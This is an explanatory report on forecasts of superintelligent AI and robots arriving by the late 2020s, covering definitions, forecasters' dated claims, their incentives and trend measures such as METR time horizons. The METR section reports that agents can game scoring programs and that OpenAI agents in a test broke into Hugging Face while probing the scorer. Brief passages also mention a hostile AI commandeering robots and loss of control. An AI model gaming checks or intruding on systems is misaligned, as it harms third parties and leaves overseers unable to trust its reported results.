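# Superintelligent AI in data centres and robot bodies by the late 2020s: the forecasts and how credible they are

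## What exactly is being predicted?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field of thought. Nobody has yet demonstrated one. Since about 2025, some AI developers and forecasters have predicted that it will arrive in the late 2020s (2027 to 2029). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. The prediction is often part of a larger one, in which the systems run in enormous numbers in data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where AI programs do their computing, and before long work in the physical world through robots. Some parts of this larger prediction could come true while others fail.

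### AGI and superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is one of those activities. His standard is very high, because a machine that outdid every living physicist but drafted worse contracts than a competent solicitor would not meet it.

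Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term slightly less strictly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could fall short in a few domains and still qualify, but a narrow lead over humans would not be enough. Bostrom also thought that a system might reach this level through better thinking, through speed alone, or by combining many lesser minds into a whole that outperforms any person. This last possibility is one reason forecasters care how many copies of a model a data centre can run.

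Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. It usually means a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Bostrom's nearest equivalent was "human-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet Bostrom's definition without meeting OpenAI's, which also includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing because it isn't limited to cognitive work. None of these definitions involves consciousness.

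### How people use the word in 2026

Company leaders often define superintelligence much less strictly than Bostrom does. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, though he said he could be wrong. According to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), he also expected superintelligence, at some point in its development, to do better research than the best scientists. His estimate of a couple of years applied only to the early versions, so treating it as a date for surpassing the best scientists overstates his forecast.

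Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has used "superintelligence" in yet another sense. His "humanist superintelligence" consists of systems that solve particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". By Bostrom's definition, that is close to a contradiction. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades, so they would already count as superintelligent if excellence in one domain were enough.

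On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. The order's third section defines the new term to mean whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, which probably covers spam filters.

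Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition closer to the order's grand language. No public version had appeared by early December 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statute.

On the day of the order, Trump and six technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls on the leading AI models that companies train and deploy now, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Signing it did not require believing that any machine had surpassed human experts or soon would. Trump explained the name by saying that "the other word is a fake word" (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*). In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates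 American listed companies, would make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge in court.

A forecast of superintelligence is hard to judge if it doesn't define the term. Suppose somebody says in 2026 that superintelligence will arrive by 2028. In 2028 a company releases a system that beats specialists at designing drugs and markets it as superintelligent, or a federal agency announces that it has bought ten thousand SI licences. The forecast has now come true as worded, and people may credit the forecaster with having foreseen Good's machine when nothing like it exists. A sceptic can also take advantage of loose wording, by answering every new achievement with the claim that real superintelligence would need more.

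### The milestones on the way

One solution is to name milestones by what a system can do. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a sequence of such milestones that many others have adopted.

The prediction starts with the automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. At that stage, people still decide which ideas to pursue and which experiments get scarce computing time, a judgement researchers call "research taste".

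The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would choose to have only automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Because the human team in this comparison has no AI tools, a company could pass the milestone and still gain something from keeping people on staff.

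A superhuman AI researcher might still be mediocre at tax law. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defined in its December 2025 forecasting model as AI whose lead over the best humans is at least twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

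The milestones are in this order because automated researchers are expected to build better AI, which would then master the remaining fields. People disagree about how quickly that would happen, and without an estimate of the speed, a forecast for one milestone is little help in predicting the next. The terms are also used loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, urged his readers in November 2026 to be precise about which event a timeline is for, but in the same post he used "superintelligence" for systems at both of the middle milestones.

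### Four claims in one picture

The popular expectation combines four claims:

- Existence: somebody builds a superintelligent system.
- Copies: data centres can run very many copies of it at once.
- Robot control: software can control robots well enough for general physical work, in places the robots have not seen before.
- Robot numbers: factories build such robots in large numbers, and customers put them to work.

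The claim about copies can be true only if a superintelligence exists and there is enough hardware to run the copies. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, so it is easy to duplicate, but each copy takes up chips for as long as it runs. The first superintelligence might need so many chips that only a few thousand copies could run.

Robot control is less closely tied to whether superintelligence exists. A less capable system that specialises in movement might control robots well before any superintelligence is built. The definitions above all concern intellectual work, so a system could also meet them and still struggle to fasten a shirt button. A superintelligence would presumably speed up robot research, but robots learn partly from physical trials, which take time.

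The number of robots depends on how well they can be controlled, since few customers will buy a machine that cannot do the job. It also depends on motors, batteries, factories, money and safety approvals. A manufacturer can still build thousands of poorly controlled robots, so production figures alone would not show how well the robots are controlled.

Some invented figures show how much the dependencies matter. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2029. If it exists, the copies claim has an 80% chance of being true. If both hold, the robot control claim has a 50% chance, and if all three hold, the claim about robot numbers has a 20% chance. The chance that all four are true is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%. Someone who expects a superintelligence to solve robotics and manufacturing quickly might raise the last two figures to 90% and 60%, bringing the product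 to about 22% without changing the estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

The scenario also requires an AI in a data centre to direct a robot somewhere else. Distance makes this awkward, though not impossible. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and return, and the network equipment and the AI model add further delays. This is too slow for the corrections a two-legged robot needs when it starts to tip over.

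Engineers can work around the delay by dividing control between the large model and the robot. The robot sends camera images to the large model, which sends back an instruction every second or so, such as "put the mug in the rack". A smaller network on the robot, often a vision-language-action model, uses the instruction and camera images to produce movements many times a second. Simpler controllers adjust the motors even faster to maintain the robot's balance and grip. If the connection drops, the robot has to stop safely by itself.

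The large model therefore does not have to fit inside the robot, and one data centre could direct thousands of machines. But robots that work this way compete for the same chips as every other copy of the model.

### How to read a dated forecast

A forecaster who names a year may mean the single most likely year or the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. In AI forecasts the median can be much later than the most likely year, because much of the probability is concentrated in the near future and the rest is spread over decades.

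| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 9% | 49% |
| 2030 | 7% | 56% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 76% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that it will not happen that year. The median is 2030 because the running total of the probabilities first passes 50% in that year. "Most likely 2027", "median 2030" and "about even odds by the end of 2029" all describe the same set of beliefs. Many readers of *AI 2027* confused the most likely year with the median. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

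Many forecasts are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional figure, the reader has to weight the cases with and without a slowdown by how likely each is. If the chance is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 48%. In the same post, they call for a pause in frontier development. If companies and governments took that advice and no such researcher appeared, the forecast would be untested rather than wrong. The word "substantial" is also vague. It presumably covers an international agreement and excludes a fortnight's pause at one company, but many possible slowdowns fall between the two.

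The word "could" carries no probability on its own, and somebody who thinks an event has a 5% chance can truthfully say that it could happen. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". "Could" can also refer to ability. "AI could automate all office work by 2028" may mean that this might happen, or that a system able to do it will exist by then, whether or not any employer has used it.

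Headlines tend to leave out hedges. Altman said early versions of superintelligence "may be only a couple of years away", but The News International's headline presented this as a prediction of superintelligence "by 2028". That date is also ambiguous, since some people use "by 2028" to mean before the year begins and others before it ends.

### What would settle each claim by 31 December 2029

The thresholds below are partly arbitrary. They are useful only if people accept them, or name others, before the results come in.

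To test whether superintelligent AI exists, outside examiners would choose long tasks from perhaps thirty fields, including some that take an expert weeks, after the developer had finished training the system. The leading people in each field would attempt the same tasks. Judges who did not know who had produced each piece of work would have to prefer the AI's by a wide margin in nearly every field. Narrow wins in every field would establish only top-expert-dominating AI. High scores on published tests would not be enough, because developers can train for them. The examiners would also need access to unreleased models, because otherwise a negative result in 2029 would mean only that nobody had shown such a system in public.

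Testing the copies claim means dividing the number of available chips by the number that one copy uses while working at least as fast as a person. An audited result above one million would fairly count as "very many", since it is far more than the research staff of any company. The claim fails if no superintelligence exists, however many lesser systems are running.

A test of robot control would place one model of robot in fifty homes and workplaces that its maker had never seen. The residents and employers would choose the jobs. The robots would work full days for a month without remote operation, and observers would record every time a person had to rescue one. To pass, the robots would need to come close to a competent new employee in speed and reliability. A company's own videos cannot settle the question because they can leave out failed attempts and a person operating the robot off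 camera with a headset and hand controls.

A reasonable threshold for robot numbers is one million robots in paid general work on the closing date, confirmed by customers or service records. Orders, factory capacity and shipments all overstate how many robots are in use. Robots that collect training data, entertain visitors or repeat one motion on an assembly line should not count. Whoever counts the robots also needs to decide early whether machines on wheels qualify, because some tallies of humanoid robots include them and others are limited to robots with legs.

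## Who expects this by the late 2020s, and in what words?

The most widely quoted forecasts come from three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Elon Musk of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Some researchers give similar dates, while a few prominent people in the industry expect a longer wait. In the table, a dash means the statement did not cover that topic.

| Speaker and date | Occasion | AI in data centres | Robots |
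|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Essay | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days"; may take longer | – |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Essay | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026; could take much longer | No date |
| Masayoshi Son (SoftBank), October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | Superintelligence in 2035 | – |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), March 2025 | Remarks at Nvidia's conference | – | Wide use in factories in under five years |
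| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Essay | Systems that reach new insights likely in 2026 | May do real-world tasks in 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Essay | The same "country" possibly one to two years away; could be considerably further | No date |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2026 | Panel at Davos | About a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade | – |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Interview at Davos | Smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027; smarter than all humanity by 2030 or 2031 | Tesla's Optimus on public sale by the end of 2027 |
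| Elon Musk, February 2026 | Remarks on Optimus | – | "Massive impact by 2029" |
| Sam Altman, February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | Early superintelligence in a couple of years; most intellectual capacity inside data centres by the end of 2028; could be wrong | – |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | Post on X | Superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Excluded |
| Elon Musk, September 2026 | Posts on X | Ahead of humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | At least a billion humanoids within ten years |
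| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Podcast | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | No date |

### What they say about AI

Altman first wrote, in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his own website, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from publication is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, so on most readings the phrase means a date after the late 2020s. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that if OpenAI was right, by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

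That forecast is a version of the copies claim, and it is hard to check because Altman gave no unit for intellectual capacity. A large enough number of copies might fulfil it even if none were superintelligent. For example, if data centres ran twenty billion copies of a program about as able as an average office worker, the copies would outnumber humanity.

OpenAI has also set a narrower target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman cautioned, "We may totally fail at this goal" (Sheridan, 2026). A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may sensibly aim for a date it has only a modest chance of meeting.

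Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his date applies to both the system existing and the copies running. This standard is close to top-expert-dominating AI but lower than Bostrom's, because a system could be smarter than Nobel laureates without being much smarter.

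In that essay, 2026 was the earliest date, and Amodei added that it could take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he kept his definition and moved the earliest date to one or two years ahead. He also asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. That year is part of a thought experiment, though it is easy to quote as a prediction.

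Musk hedges less. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of his Davos interview, he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be "no later than next year" (2027). He put AI that is smarter than all of humanity collectively at 2030 or 2031, after the late 2020s. A system only slightly smarter than the cleverest person alive could meet the first standard, but the second goes well beyond Bostrom's definition.

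Musk's wording changed again that summer. In a post on 31 August, reproduced in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026), he said AI would be superhuman by the end of 2027 at anything digital "that doesn't require shaping atoms". About three weeks later he dropped the exception in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had reposted his own 2021 forecast that nearly every science would in effect become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk replied that Chollet had been too conservative and that AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*).

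The two men were forecasting different things. Chemistry could become mostly computation while chemists remained better than any program at deciding which reactions are worth studying. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) similarly cites experts who caution that a growing role for AI in research need not mean mastery of every discipline.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers do not slow down. Christiano is a safety researcher who runs no AI company but helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible. His surrounding remarks, given in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), make clear that he meant systems much better than humans at almost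 everything, which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. His estimate still leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year, and a higher chance if companies slow down.

Christiano also gave three public lectures in Toronto that month. At the second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that the world could have billions of AI systems outperforming the best humans at everything in four years, if progress since 2018 is a guide. That would put billions of such systems in November 2030, just outside the late 2020s. In the text of the lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to derive a probability,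 and that any number is a subjective opinion.

Other industry insiders expect superintelligence later. Hassabis gives even odds by 2030, but only for AGI. Son's date of 2035 is for something far more extreme, an AI ten thousand times smarter than a human. Neither statement supports the claim that superintelligence will probably exist by 2029, although both men are often listed among people who think it is near.

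### Robots usually get a later date

Forecasts usually put the AI before the robots, as Musk's September posts did. He expected AI to lead in every field by 2028 at the latest, and a billion humanoid robots by 2036. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, has personally forecast such AI for the end of 2027 and expects robots to come later.

Neither Amodei nor Christiano gives a separate date for robots. The system in Amodei's essays has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He expected the physical world to slow it down at first, because experiments take time and it would need to obtain hardware. His best-known prediction about its effects was that biology and medicine might make 50 to 100 years' progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2026, his earliest date, that period would end between 2031 and 2036.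 For Christiano, robots matter mainly as one of the things a hostile AI might commandeer, which requires somebody to have built them already.

The clearest exception is Musk, who gave dates for both halves of the forecast at Davos. He predicted AI smarter than any human by 2027 and Optimus on sale to the public by the end of that year. He said sales would begin once Tesla was confident of the robot's reliability, safety and range of abilities, by which point "you can basically ask it to do anything you'd like". This is nearly the full claim about robot control. He said Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factory at the time, and he gave no date in that interview for the billions of robots he eventually expected.

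Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, puts robots that can do "tasks in the real world" in 2027, several years before his 2024 essay places superintelligence. This appears to reverse the order, but "tasks" could mean anything from folding a towel to running a household, and robot vacuum cleaners already do one task. The date can be earlier if the robots need to do fewer tasks.

People who sell robots, or the chips for them, often make forecasts that neither mention superintelligence nor depend on it. Huang told reporters in March 2025 that wide use of humanoid robots in manufacturing was less than five years away, meaning before the spring of 2030. Brett Adcock, the head of the robot maker Figure, wrote early in 2025 that his company could ship 100,000 robots over the following four years. Bernt Børnich's company 1X was more modest when it opened orders for its household robot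 NEO in October 2025. It promised the first deliveries for 2026 and planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

### How the dates have moved

In 2020 Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos he moved the first date to 2026 or 2027 and the second to 2030 or 2031. By September 2026 he was saying the end of 2027, or 2028. His wording varied, so these are not all forecasts of the same event, but since early 2024 he has kept predicting that AI will pass the best humans in roughly one to two years.

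Amodei's earliest date also slipped from 2026 to about 2027 in the fifteen months between his essays. This counts against him less than a missed prediction would, because he gave 2026 only as the early end of a wide range. But a forecaster who keeps postponing his earliest date is hard to prove wrong, and the next date will probably slip too.

Altman has moved the other way, from the early 2030s to about 2028, although his newer forecast is for "early versions". Christiano has moved furthest. On Patel's podcast in 2023, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel's summary of the episode, in *Paul Christiano*, called these timelines "relatively modest" but did not define the event, so the comparison with Christiano's 2026 forecast is only approximate. Even so, moving from 15% within about seven years to a third within one year is a very large change. Christiano has said that his most obvious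 forecasting mistake was expecting AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

The forecasts have therefore converged on 2027 and 2028 from both directions. The November 2026 forecasts share much of their evidence, so they are not fully independent. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and thezvi quotes him citing METR's estimate as the reason. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, would probably come in 2027 after all.

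Christiano cited the METR report too, but he also pointed to a surge of AI-driven results in mathematics in October, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's advances. He argued that machine learning research resembles mathematics in some ways and so could see a similar jump, although it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

The people involved also know one another well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that fear extreme risks from AI as a small world, and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra said in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" is an important hedge, because it means she extended a trend without correcting for things that might change it. According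 to the magazine, even in this circle the consensus is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Who gains from an early date

AI companies need a great deal of money before they can earn it back. In *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with Musk published by Patel, the co-host John Collison said that AI developers had been raising tens of billions of dollars from private investors. Investors who expect superintelligence in two years have a reason to pay more now for shares in the company they think will build it. Forecasting an early date can also help a company recruit staff and get attention from governments. Son has a similar interest because SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

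Musk acknowledged the problem during the same interview. When Collison asked about a possible SpaceX share offering, Musk replied that "you can't hype companies that might go public". He had just made two forecasts that would make SpaceX shares attractive to anyone who believed them. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing capacity each year than existed on Earth.

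Musk's pay at Tesla is a more direct interest, though its terms offer only limited reward for early dates. Under the award shareholders approved in November 2025, he can earn about 424 million shares in twelve equal portions over ten years, according to Tesla's proxy statement for the vote. To earn each portion, he has to meet one target for Tesla's market value, starting at $2 trillion and rising to $8.5 trillion, and one of twelve operational targets. One operational target is to deliver a million robots. The others concern vehicles, self-driving subscriptions, robotaxis and profits.

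The robot target has no deadline in the late 2020s, so a million robots delivered in 2034 would count as much as a million delivered in 2029. It also does not require superintelligence. The market value targets matter more here, because every portion depends on one of them and investors value Tesla partly on what they expect its robots to earn. A confident forecast about Optimus can therefore raise the share price years before Tesla delivers the robots, although Musk would have to keep the price up for long enough, and promising too much could eventually hurt him.

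A speaker's financial interests do not always favour early dates, so one has to work out which forecast they favour, as well as whether they exist. Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, so talk of imminent superintelligence ought to suit him. But he also wants to sell to China, and the case for American export controls is stronger if the next few years will decide who leads in AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that he resisted the idea that those years are particularly "critical", and argues that his policy views may be good for Nvidia's market share.

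### Insiders who ask for a slowdown

The usual reply to suspicion about motives is that people with inside knowledge hold the same views when they have little to sell. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In his personal view, developers should probably slow down now, and the risk of losing control of AI within a year is nearer to 10% than to 1%. These statements seem unlikely to raise OpenAI's value.

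Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares in it, which made up most of his wealth, rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He and his colleagues now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Amodei's case is less clear, because he runs a company that is still building the systems he warns about. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a five-part plan for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law. A sceptic can answer that warnings advertise a product's power and that regulation may hurt smaller rivals more, and both effects are possible. But it is hard to explain Christiano's or Kokotajlo's position this way, and their dates are at least as early as Amodei's.

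These examples are good evidence that many of the forecasts are sincere, so the early dates are not only marketing. They are weaker evidence that the dates are right, because sincere people can share a mistake, particularly when they rely on the same report. Outsiders cannot check that report properly because Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could help competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra herself said the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

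The insiders' advantage is also limited to software. Someone who works at Anthropic or sits on an OpenAI board might get an early look at a model that can do a researcher's job, but would learn much less about whether a robot hand can survive a year of washing dishes. Musk has the best view of both AI development and robot manufacturing among the people in the table, but he is also the one whose pay award is tied to robot numbers.

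## How fast is AI improving, and does the trend point to the late 2020s?

Several of the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 cited measurements of how fast AI is improving. METR, whose report on Anthropic prompted some of those changes, also publishes the most widely quoted measure. It expresses a model's ability as a length of time, which tempts people to extend the trend to a date.

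### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a minute and badly on tasks that take people days, so METR fits a curve to the results:

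p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a k of 1 would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. An employer who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

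The 16 hours are human working time, and the model may finish much sooner. The people are often contractors new to the project, so an employee who knew it well might need less time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
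| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last entry is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

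The shortage of long tasks had been growing for some time. METR (2025) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculations took contractors eight hours or less, and that it was building longer ones. Then Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

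Estimates of the doubling time vary with the models they include. METR's January table gives about six and a half months (196 days) for the whole series since 2019, but only about three months (89 days) for models since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic estimated roughly four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the same trend, gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

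If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it grows more than tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. A trend fitted only to recent models shows a real change of pace sooner, but one unusual model can also distort it more.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

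| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

With the faster doubling time, AI would complete half of all year-long tasks of this kind well before the end of 2029, and with the slower one, shortly after. The trend therefore points to a long time horizon by the late 2020s, but that is some way short of superintelligence.

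No one has measured AI performance on tasks anywhere near a working year long, which is 125 times the longest horizon METR considers reliable. Testing it directly would be extremely expensive, because timing three people on each of thirty year-long tasks would take 90 years of paid work.

The 50% standard is also low for work that takes a year, since half the attempts would fail. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Mythos should have an 80% horizon of around six hours. From that starting point, AI would reach a horizon of one working year at 80% reliability around the beginning of 2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, and early in 2031 if it doubles every seven.

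METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. As Understanding AI observed, they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. A year of a product manager's work involves changing instructions, colleagues who disagree, and decisions whose results may take months to appear. It would be hard to score that work automatically or to train a model on it.

Easy checking also makes cheating possible. An AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer) may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and anyone who doesn't notice will record a success. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

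Even a perfectly measured long horizon would not amount to superintelligence, which requires work that the best people could not match. Horizons are measured by the time a skilled person needs for a task, so a model with a one-year horizon would be doing what a skilled person could do in a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI measures progress differently, by combining scores from many tests into one number for each model. A raw average would not work, because developers run different models on different tests and the tests vary in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, using a formula of this form:

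expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale if other models' scores link their tests, as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

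GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this scale. OpenAI's o1 model scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate was 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, so publicly available models have kept improving at the faster pace but have not clearly sped up again.

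At 15 points a year, the best model would score about 217 at the end of 2029. That would be a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, somewhat larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. But no score on the index marks superintelligence, and equal gains in points don't necessarily bring equal gains in usefulness.

The 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power per answer, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

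Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This may be because recent training has not focused on working under those limits. If so, part of the faster progress elsewhere comes from training on the kinds of work that most tests measure.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies choose to release, but Anthropic let METR see more. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's scores for unreleased models, its computing use, its headcount and its spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

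METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

METR also considered the interviews and other internal data, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprising if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the METR staff who worked on it did not all agree.

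Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety and performance document published with the model, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

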